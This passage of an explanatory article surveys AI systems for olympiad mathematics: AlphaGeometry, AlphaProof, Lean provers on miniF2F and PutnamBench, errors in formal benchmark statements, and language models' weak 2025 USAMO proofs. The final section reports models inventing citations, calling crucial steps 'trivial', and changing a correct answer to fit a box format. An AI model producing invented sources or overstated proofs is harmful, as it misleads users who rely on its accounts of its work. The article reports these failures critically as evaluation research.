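The figure of 10 for Wu's method was too low. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the method three months later in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found that it solved 15 of the 30 problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21, without a neural network. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry system raised the total to 27, above the average gold medallist's score.

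The commenter expected a coordinate program to solve most IMO geometry problems. That was somewhat optimistic, since Wu's method alone solved half of a favourable selection. But the score of 21 out of 30 without any machine learning is closer to that guess than the result in the original table.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) raises more doubt about the language model's contribution. Its program added auxiliary points at random instead of using a language model, ran a symbolic engine, and repeated this up to 4,096 times per problem. It solved 25 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors. A second version, HAGeo, gave priority to points with special properties, such as lying where three or more lines meet, and solved 28.

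This doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance, because Duan and colleagues had also improved the engine. Theirs could handle two names for the same point, which the original could not. It also ran about 20 times as fast, which makes random guessing more effective because each guess takes less time to test.

Duan and colleagues also compared the systems on 409 problems that were harder on average. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, the random-point method 50% and HAGeo 64%, with roughly similar numbers of attempts. But they gave AlphaGeometry a much narrower search than in the original work so that it would fit on one 64-core machine, so 43% probably understates its ability.

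Duan and colleagues found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. Its solution to Problem 1 of IMO 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it, so they credit the system with 24. Google DeepMind had said that a computer verified every solution, but Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake.

### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2 improved nearly every part of the system, including the formal language used to state problems. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, the original language covered 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The new one covers 88% because it can express moving points, sums of angles or lengths, and questions that ask for an unknown angle. It still can't express inequalities, three-dimensional geometry or problems with a variable number of points.

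The team also made the symbolic engine over 300 times as fast. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve alone, the average time for a full round of deductions fell from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. Part of the gain came from a better way of finding similar triangles. The new engine calculates a label for each triangle's shape and looks for repeats, while the old one compared huge numbers of combinations of points.

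The new engine can also prove that two points are the same. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a certain circle. The language model can suggest a new point X′ where a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X′ and X are the same point, so X is on the circle. This is often much easier than a direct proof, because X′ is on the circle by construction and the engine can use facts about angles in circles.

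The new language models learned from about 300 million synthetic theorems, half of which needed auxiliary points, compared with 9% before. Several searches now run in parallel with different settings. Each search stores the facts it proves about the original diagram where the others can use them.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems in the older test. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested it on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, splitting some into parts to make 50. The system solved 42, compared with 27 for the original AlphaGeometry and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Six of the eight failures were problems it could not express. The other two needed advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacked.

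Even here, much of the success depended on search. When limited to their single best guess per problem, the language models solved only 2 of the 26 problems that needed auxiliary points. With 32 varied guesses they solved 9, and the full search solved most of them. This fits Duan and colleagues' finding that many attempts that each take little compute can make up for weaker suggestions.

### AlphaProof

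AlphaProof covers the olympiad subjects other than geometry and writes its proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full account, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, in 2025, 16 months after the contest.

A person using Lean usually builds a proof from short commands called tactics. Lean displays the known facts and the goals still to prove, and each tactic changes that display. Hubert and colleagues treated this as a game like chess, in which the display is the position and a tactic is a move. This let them adapt AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

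AlphaProof needed many problems to practice on, but people had written few olympiad-style problems in Lean. The team trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems into Lean, a task called autoformalization. The model first learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. It then wrote its own translations of some problems that already had a correct one, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. The translations it proved equivalent became new training examples.

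The resulting translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in many ways. On 50 representative IMO problems, its translations were correct 60% of the time overall, 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. Mistakes did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

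AlphaProof's proof network is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on general code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. From the current position in a proof, it outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search uses the estimates to decide which lines to explore further, while Lean rejects invalid tactics.

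AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need a proof. If one branch needs three more steps and another needs seven, AlphaProof values the position at −7, the length of the longer branch, rather than −10. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Only attempts that end in a proof or disproof accepted by Lean add their steps to the network's training data. The program concentrates on problems it solves only some of the time, and gives hard problems more search time. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU AI chips for 20 days. Autoformalization took another 100,000 TPU-days.

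### Practising on variants of one problem

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn while it works, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target problem in Lean, including special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. For a question about all real numbers, one variant might cover only integers. The program generates further variants from the most promising ones until it has hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and the target until it solves the target or runs out of time.

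The team measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, which experts had translated into Lean.

| Method | Average computing per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

Training on variants helped, but the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the one in the second row and was about 15 percentage points higher. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

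### IMO 2024, problem by problem

Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected the problems, agreed in advance to mark any solutions by the IMO's rules.

People translated the problems by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and the translators left the answer blank for the system to find. The public version of Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones before attempting a full proof.

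Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. A candidate such as "all integers" fails quickly, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 within ten minutes each, and 98% for Problem 2. For Problem 6 it managed only 7%, so quick checks hardly narrowed the choice.

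| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

Gold required 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A student with the same four solutions, worth 28 points, could have reached gold with one point of partial credit on Problem 3 or 5. AlphaProof could not earn partial credit because it outputs only complete Lean proofs.

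AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It took no longer than Problem 1, so what was hard for students didn't closely match what was hard for the machine. On the geometry problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E that formed a right angle with A and B, which created the similar triangles it needed. A team member told the Lean community (2024) that human experts had added the explanatory comments in the AlphaProof solutions that Google DeepMind published.

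Scientific American suggested that the combinatorics problems may have defeated AlphaProof because they are hard to translate into Lean. Problem 5 was hard to translate, and the experts' attempts on the first day failed. They eventually translated both problems, but AlphaProof still couldn't solve them. The difficulty of translation may have mattered earlier, by leaving AlphaProof with fewer good combinatorics problems to train on. Its 20% success rate on past problems, which experts had translated correctly, also suggests that the weakness was partly in AlphaProof itself.

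### Was it really a silver medal?

The most serious objection is that AlphaProof spent at least two days on each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours in total. Within the contest's time limit, only Problem 4 would have counted, for 7 points, and bronze required 16. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply that demonstrating a capability often takes a lot of resources, which later work can reduce. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't make the performance equivalent to a silver medallist's.

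The human translation matters less, because the judges told the team beforehand that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that contestants can also get the problems in their own language. That comparison is a bit generous, since translating a problem into another human language is quicker than formalizing it. Still, the translators didn't supply the answers, and in a side experiment the automatic translator successfully translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved. Automatic translation was less certain to work for geometry, where Gemini had correctly translated 33 of the 44 past IMO problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language could express.

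A third complaint is that no single system earned the 28 points. AlphaProof could not attempt the geometry problem because Lean's mathematical library then lacked basic tools for olympiad geometry, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. A general language model supplied the candidate answers. Google DeepMind also tried a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language and called the results promising, but published no score.

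The gold-medal models of July 2025 answered all three objections by reading the problems and writing the proofs in English. OpenAI said its model kept to the contest's time limit. Google's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, was also faster than AlphaProof, according to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai. Neither company needed a separate geometry program. But Lean no longer guaranteed that the proofs were correct, so people once again had to judge each one.

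Hubert and colleagues thought that training a system like AlphaProof was probably too expensive for most academic groups. By 2026, Cline's unofficial gold-level run cost 12 cents.

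## 2021 to 2026: the Lean benchmarks miniF2F and PutnamBench

Researchers who build provers for Lean usually compare them on two public collections of contest problems, miniF2F from 2021 and PutnamBench from 2024. The methods first tested on PutnamBench could prove only one of its 640 problems in Lean. By August 2026, one system had proved all 672 problems then in the set. Both collections contained many formal statements that didn't match the original problems, which affects what the scores mean.

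### miniF2F

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) is a set of 488 problems translated by hand into Lean and other formal languages. "F2F" stands for formal-to-formal, the format of the IMO Grand Challenge, and the benchmark was meant as a stepping stone towards that challenge.

Only 40 of miniF2F's 488 problems come from the IMO. Another 260 come from the MATH benchmark, 120 from the AMC and AIME (two easier American contests), and 68 from course material and similar exercises. Half of the problems form the test set. The benchmark has little geometry or combinatorics, because formal languages then had few tools for either. AlphaProof later did worst in combinatorics.

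For the many contest problems that require an answer, Zheng and colleagues included it in the formal statement. In an AMC problem from 2000, for example, two non-zero numbers satisfy ab = a − b, and contestants must choose which of five values a/b + b/a − ab could take. In the Lean version, the task is to prove that the value is 2. The researchers admitted that including the answer can make a problem much easier, and expected it to complicate fair comparisons with human contestants.

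The first language model tested on miniF2F in Lean was GPT-f, an OpenAI model with 700 million parameters. It solved 24.6% of the test problems with one attempt at each and 29.2% with eight. A program without a neural network, which tried combinations of 17 standard tactics, solved 18%. GPT-f's proofs averaged 2.5 steps, and it rarely solved problems that needed more than two non-trivial steps.

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-f with GPT-3, a larger model that answered questions in English. GPT-f proved 51.4% of the algebra problems taken from MATH, while GPT-3 had scored 6.0% on MATH algebra. The comparison favors GPT-f because its problem statements included the answers, which GPT-3 had to find.

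### PutnamBench

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *PutnamBench* as a harder test, partly because standard automated solvers could do many miniF2F problems immediately. They translated 640 Putnam problems into the proof languages Lean and Isabelle, and 412 of them into a third, Coq. The problems cover university subjects such as analysis and linear algebra, which the IMO leaves out. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the formal statements, taking about 25 minutes for each, and a second person checked every one.

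About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench stores the answer separately, so testers can either hide it or supply it. Tsoukalas (2024) explained in *PutnamBench*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that the benchmark's team filled in the correct answers before running its tests.

Even with this help, GPT-4o proved only one of the Lean problems, with ten attempts at each. All the methods combined solved six problems across the three languages. Tsoukalas and colleagues thought these six were among the easiest ever set in the Putnam, and called the benchmark a hard open challenge. They wrote in their 2024 conference slides, also titled *PutnamBench*, that progress would need "significant breakthroughs" in planning proofs through intermediate results and in using existing libraries of formal mathematics. Planning was central to the later provers, though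 the breakthroughs came quickly.

### A Lean proof, line by line

The only problem solved in Lean was Problem B1 from 1988. The task is to prove that if a and b are whole numbers of at least 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. This is GPT-4o's proof, as Tsoukalas and colleagues print it.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem putnam_1988_b1 :` | Gives the theorem a name. |
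| `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2, ∃ x y z : ℤ,` | For all a and b of at least 2, there are integers x, y and z such that |
| `x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧` | all three are positive, and |
| `a * b = x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 := by` | the equation holds. The proof starts after `by`. |
| `intro a ha b hb` | Takes any a and b, and names the facts a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2 `ha` and `hb`. |
| `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` | Chooses x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. |
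| `constructor` | Separates the first goal, x > 0, from the rest. |
| `linarith` | Proves a − 1 > 0 from a ≥ 2. |
| `constructor` | Separates the next goal, y > 0. |
| `linarith` | Proves b − 1 > 0 from b ≥ 2. |
| `constructor` | Separates z > 0 from the equation. |
| `linarith` | Proves 1 > 0. |
| `ring` | Multiplies out both sides of the equation and confirms that they are equal. |

The only idea in the proof is the choice of x, y and z. With those values, the right-hand side is (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which simplifies to ab, and Lean's automatic tactics complete the proof.

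Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets a file compile with gaps in the proof, so a benchmark needs rules about what counts as solved. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) requires that the file compile, the theorem be unchanged, and the proof rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes `sorry`.

### Predicting one step at a time

GPT-f and other early provers built a proof one tactic at a time. At each position, GPT-f generated 16 tactics, Lean ran them, and a search program continued from the most promising result. Each attempt expanded up to 128 positions.

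Search lets a prover recover from a bad step. COPRA, a program that prompts GPT-4 for one step at a time, first tried x = 1, y = 1 and z = ab − 1 on the Coq version of the 1988 problem. Those values make the right-hand side 2ab, so the proof could not be completed. COPRA backtracked and chose 1, a − 1 and b − 1, which worked.

In 2022 OpenAI researchers used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for proofs and training on the proofs found. Each round can enable the model to prove harder problems, and it adds training data without people having to write more Lean. Another system from that year, HTPS, used a tree search like those in game-playing programs and continued training while it searched. AlphaProof later combined tree search and reinforcement learning on a far larger scale.

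ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) argued that working tactic by tactic is too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. A person planning a proof thinks about which intermediate facts would help, and a single tactic is often a much smaller step.

### Writing the whole proof at once

A whole-proof model writes a complete Lean proof, which Lean then checks once. From 2025, the better models reasoned at length in ordinary language before writing the proof. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that Goedel-Prover's longest proof on miniF2F had about ten lines, while Kimina-Prover, which allowed much longer outputs, could write proofs of a few hundred lines.

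These models usually make many attempts at each problem. A score labelled "pass@1024" counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of proving it at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Making this many attempts is practical because Lean automatically checks whether each proof is correct.

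*Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 92.6% on miniF2F with 1,024 attempts. On the much harder PutnamBench, it solved only 86 problems, with 184 attempts at each.

General-purpose models did even worse at first. In March 2025 Tsoukalas gave several of them one attempt at each of 657 PutnamBench problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none, DeepSeek R1 solved one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with three. The models often failed because of errors in Lean syntax. On the 1988 problem, for instance, o3-mini chose the right x, y and z but wrote the `use` command incorrectly.

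When the leaderboard record was eight problems, Tsoukalas predicted that a model could take first place if it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. The next day, another forum member posted a correct proof of the 1988 problem by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been able to run Lean and fix its mistakes.

### Planning lemmas and revising

Seed-Prover, released in July 2025, writes lemmas (useful intermediate results) before it attempts the main theorem. Lean checks each lemma separately, so the next attempt can use any lemmas proved during a failed one. *Seed-Prover* describes three settings.

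- The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and the model's own summaries. It solved Problem 2 of IMO 2022, which otherwise took up to 8,192 separate attempts.
- The medium setting also works separately on hard lemmas that the main attempt couldn't prove. Its final proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.
- The heavy setting starts with about 5,000 guesses about the problem, such as that an unknown function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising in the main proof.

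Seed-Prover scored 99.6% on miniF2F, which is all but one of the 244 test problems. On PutnamBench it solved about half.

Hilbert, from researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, uses a general reasoning model to work out the mathematics informally and a specialised model to write the Lean. If the Lean model can't prove something, Hilbert breaks it into smaller parts and tries again. *Hilbert* (2025) gives the example of a miniF2F problem about a positive whole number n for which 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is also a whole number. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed to solve it in 8,196 attempts.

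Hilbert solved it after one round of splitting. One lemma rewrites the sum as (41n + 42)/(42n). Another shows that if this is a whole number k, then k must be 1, because the sum is more than 0 and at most 41/42 + 1, which is less than 2. With k = 1, 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) adds a model trained to turn an English proof into a Lean outline, which contains the main argument with `sorry` in place of the proofs of the lemmas. During training, an outline was rewarded only if Lean accepted its structure, it had at least three lemmas, and language models rated it sound. A second model then tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with tools for running Lean, searching Lean's mathematical library and calculating in Python. If it can't prove a lemma, the system writes an outline for that lemma too. If it disproves one, the system revises the original outline.

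Aleph, by the company Logical Intelligence, follows a similar cycle of planning, proving and revising the plan. Its best-known run used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model. MerLean-Prover also uses a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, with default settings. Even fairly basic programs of this kind did well by late 2025. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) reports that its best simple method found 213 PutnamBench proofs, using code that was "mostly plumbing". By contrast, *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports 110 for the best specialised model of about 32 billion parameters.

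### The PutnamBench scores

Most figures in this table come from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The final result comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). The number of problems rose as the maintainers added to the set.

| System | Date | Solved | Attempts or computing per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | July 2024 | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
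| Self-play Theorem Prover | March 2025 | 8 of 657 | over 3,000 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 331 of 660 | 18 days on one Nvidia H20 chip |
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 581 of 660 | 10 H20-days |
| Aleph | December 2025 | 637 of 672 | $54 on average |
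| Aleph | January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $68 on average |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 on average |

Aleph went from solving 500 problems to solving 672 mainly by spending more on the problems it had failed. The company limited the first run to $100 per problem, then retried the failures with limits of $300 and $1,000, and finally allowed another $500 for the last few. The most expensive proof cost $1,469, and the longest has 7,598 lines. The whole set cost about $50,000.

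The budgets in the table are hard to compare. A member of the Lean community pointed out that the number of attempts means little once a model can run Lean repeatedly within a single attempt. Aleph ran Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem. The table does suggest that models came to solve more problems with less computing, since Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 250 more than its predecessor with a little over half as much. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, AlphaProof had solved 56% of PutnamBench with about 500 TPU-days per problem, though TPUs and H20s are different chips.

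Tsoukalas and colleagues found no existing Lean proofs of the old Putnam problems, but models could still have learned the key ideas from published solutions in English. The December 2025 Putnam tested models on new problems. Axiom Math's prover solved 8 of the 12 by the end of the contest and the other 4 over the following days, according to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 within nine hours, and *MerLean-Prover* reports that Harmonic's Aristotle solved 10. MerLean-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent, both 2026 systems, each solved all 12, but they ran after solutions had become public.

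With these results, both benchmarks are saturated. In October 2025, *Ax-Prover* already called miniF2F saturated but PutnamBench still challenging for most provers. Harder formal problems remain. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved only 33 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, which are at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams.

### Errors in the formal statements

Within half an hour of PutnamBench's announcement, a forum member reported a mistake in one of the paper's examples. The team had meant to define a condition used in the problem but had only given a variable a default value, so in Lean the theorem was a claim about every possible condition.

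A more striking error affected a 2013 problem about the areas of triangles in three-dimensional space. The Lean statement used each triangle's volume, which is always zero because a triangle is flat. The task was to prove that a certain sum involving the areas is never negative, which is obvious if they are all zero. The maintainers changed the statement, but in March 2025 Joseph Myers noted in the same discussion that it still didn't use any standard notion of area. Lean's default distance for that type of space is the largest difference between coordinates, not the straight-line distance.

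Problems with a blank for the answer had the same loophole as the Grand Challenge, since a prover could fill the blank by restating the question. One forum member used this trick to "solve" the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, in a few lines. PutnamBench avoided the loophole in its own tests by filling in the correct answers.

Ospanov and colleagues checked all of miniF2F and found that the English and Lean statements differed in more than half of the problems. Errors such as missing brackets had made 16 of the Lean statements impossible to prove. Another 88 were easier than the original, and 81 were so much easier that a contestant who proved only the Lean version would get little or no credit. Some translators had left out part of the task, added a helpful assumption, or restricted a claim about all real numbers to nonnegative ones.

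### Scores on the corrected versions

Ospanov and colleagues corrected over 300 Lean statements and released two new versions of miniF2F. One keeps the answers in the statements, while the other follows the contests' wording, so for multiple-choice problems the prover has to pick the right option and prove it is correct. The researchers gave five whole-proof models 32 attempts at each test problem.

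| Prover | Original | Corrected, answers given | Corrected, contest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every model lost between 5 and 12 points, but their order stayed the same. The original benchmark was therefore good enough to rank these models, though it overstated how well they could solve contest problems.

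The corrections also made some problems solvable, and Goedel-V2 proved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been impossible before. It proved 10 fewer in the two groups of simplified problems, for a net loss of 2. Its total fell by about 19, so most of the drop must come from other corrections or from chance differences between runs.

The 13 impossible problems limit any prover on the original miniF2F test set to 231 of 244, or 94.7%. Seed-Prover's 99.6% is only possible if someone had already repaired most of those statements. The Kimina-Prover team had fixed five, so different teams may have reported scores on slightly different versions of the benchmark.

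Aleph's perfect score on PutnamBench also depended on corrections. Aleph could read the English problems as well as the Lean statements, and it proposed fixes to 28 statements, which the maintainers accepted. Logical Intelligence says Aleph had found counterexamples to 15 statements by January 2026. No prover could have proved those 15 as written, so earlier entrants could not have achieved a perfect score. The company's cost figures leave out its spending on the 28 problems before they were fixed.

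As provers improve, people are likely to find the errors that make a problem impossible, since a strong prover's few failures are worth investigating. Errors that make a problem easier are harder to notice, because the prover succeeds and there is little reason to recheck the statement. Some statements in PutnamBench may therefore still be too easy, even though Aleph has proved every statement in the benchmark.

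### Why Lean can't catch a misstated problem

Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it checks them only against the formal statement, so it can't detect a mistranslation of the original problem. It would accept a correct proof about triangles with zero area even if the original problem was about ordinary triangles.

If a translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. For example, no natural number is less than 0, so assuming that x is such a number makes it possible to prove that x = 5. Subtraction can cause subtler errors. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, which can change the meaning of a formula that looks identical to the one in the contest.

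Language models can compare an English problem with its Lean translation, but they aren't yet reliable judges. Ospanov and colleagues tested Herald, a program that translates English problems into Lean, on the original miniF2F test set. An automatic judge based on language models accepted 97.5% of the translations, while human experts accepted 62.7%.

In another experiment, the Kimina autoformalizer translated the problems into Lean and Goedel-V2 tried to prove the translated statements. The score was 77.5% counting every proof that Lean accepted, but 49.2% after excluding proofs of statements that were far easier than the original problem. On the corrected version of the benchmark with answers given, the stricter score was 69.7%, so faults in the benchmark had caused much of the gap.

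Myers suggested that several people should formalize each problem independently, check one another's work against a list of common mistakes, and then agree on a final statement. He compared this to the IMO, where team leaders review translations of the problems and often catch errors such as "integer" for "real". He also thought it was hard to be confident in a formal statement until somebody had formally proved it, because attempting a proof tends to expose mistakes. PutnamBench had deliberately included no proofs, to keep them out of models' training data.

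## Early 2025: language models fail the USA Mathematical Olympiad

A model can fail a Lean benchmark either because it can't find the proof or because it can't write Lean. In March 2025 Petrov and colleagues removed this ambiguity by asking models for proofs in mathematical English and having people grade them. All six models in the first round scored below 5% on that year's USAMO. Four months later, other models reached gold-medal scores at the IMO.

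The low scores were striking because similar models did so well on final-answer problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, while the top 1% of human entrants got 84.4%.

### How the test worked

The USAMO took place on 19 and 20 March, and the first six models attempted the problems within hours of the problems' release. The team told the models that human judges would mark their answers and asked them to show every step, not just state the result. The team then discarded the private reasoning, removed the models' names and turned the proofs into PDFs before two judges marked each model's four attempts at a problem. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were added after the first round, so their proofs weren't fully anonymous.

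Problem 1 gives an idea of the standard. For any positive whole numbers k and d, contestants must prove that once an odd number n is large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d. With n = 11 and k = 3, for example, the base is 22 and

11³ = 1331 = 2·22² + 16·22 + 11,

so the digits are 2, 16 and 11.

A full proof is short. Since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ, it has at most k digits in base 2n. Dividing nᵏ by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ leaves a remainder, and dividing that remainder by (2n)ⁱ and rounding down gives the digit in place i, counting from 0 on the right.

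- Both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so the remainder is too.
- The remainder isn't 0, because nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even.
- The remainder is therefore at least nⁱ⁺¹, which makes the digit at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down.

Because i is at most k − 1, every digit is at least n/2ᵏ⁻¹, rounded down. This is greater than d when n is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).

The judges' marking scheme gave one point for a formula for the digits, three for taking the remainder before rounding, two for the lower bound and one for finishing the argument. A model that wrote the formula and then checked some examples would have scored one point out of seven.

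### The scores

The table gives the average totals for nine of the eleven models that Petrov and colleagues eventually tested.

| Model | Released | Score (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | after the contest | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | after the contest | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | before | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | before | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | before | 1.8 |
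| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | before | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | before | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | before | 0.9 |

The other two of the four best models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, came out in April, so all four appeared after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out only five days after it, which left little time to train on published solutions. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out about ten weeks after the contest, so contamination is harder to rule out.

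Only one of the 168 proofs from the seven older models got full marks, an attempt by Grok 3 at Problem 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 6 points on six of its 24 attempts. It averaged 6.5 on Problem 1, 3.5 on Problem 4, and close to zero on the other problems. Running o1-pro cost $203, compared with $1.11 for o3-mini, but it scored only 0.3 points higher.

Problem 4 was a geometry problem. The eleven models made 44 attempts at it, and nine were correct. All nine used lengthy algebra and no geometric idea. Petrov and colleagues found this worrying because such calculations rarely work on harder problems, though a correct calculation still earns full marks.

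The headline result of Petrov and colleagues' paper changed as they added models. In the original version of 27 March, no model scored above 5%. By 30 April, the abstract gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% and every other model less than 5%. In the version for a workshop at the ICML conference, no model exceeded 30% and most stayed below 5%. People who quote 5%, 25% or 30% may therefore all be quoting the same paper. The workshop version's abstract still referred to testing within hours of the problems' release, which can't apply to a model from late May.

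### How the proofs went wrong

The judges recorded the first serious error in each proof. The most common was faulty logic, often a missing step. Petrov and colleagues single out o3-mini for calling steps "trivial" when the whole proof depended on them. Its proofs also relied on unstated assumptions. Problem 4 asks for a proof that a point C is halfway between two points on a circle, and o3-mini's proof assumed that C lay outside the circle. Such a midpoint is always inside the circle, so the assumption contradicted the claim to be proved.

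Models also generalized from a few cases. In Problem 2, every degree-k divisor of a certain polynomial has a zero coefficient, and contestants must prove that the polynomial has a nonreal root. Flash Thinking tried the polynomial with roots 1, 2, 3, …, n, found a divisor with no zero coefficients, and claimed that this proved the theorem for all polynomials. The argument fails for other roots, such as 1 and −1, which give x² − 1, where the coefficient of x is zero.

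Gemini 2.5 Pro invented sources in its attempts at Problem 6, which is about sharing cupcakes around a circle among people who value them differently. In all four attempts, it cited works that the researchers couldn't find, including a supposed 2021 paper with an emoji in its title. The "known result" it attributed to that paper was almost the same as the statement it had to prove, but without the condition that certain groups of cupcakes be next to each other.

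Then there were the boxes. Developers commonly train models to put a final answer in a box, where a program can find it. Problem 5 asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. QwQ correctly concluded that the answer was all even numbers. It then reasoned that the box needed a single number and submitted 2. On Problem 6, Flash Thinking wrote that it needed further investigation to construct the correct argument, and then gave its final answer as "Yes", although the problem doesn't ask a yes-or-no question.

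The judges also found that models tended to repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Problem 3 asks which of two players can force a win, and most models chose the wrong one. The models were generally good at arithmetic, with the original DeepSeek-R1 as the main exception. On Problem 5, it rejected k = 4 after calculating the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which isn't divisible by 8. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8.

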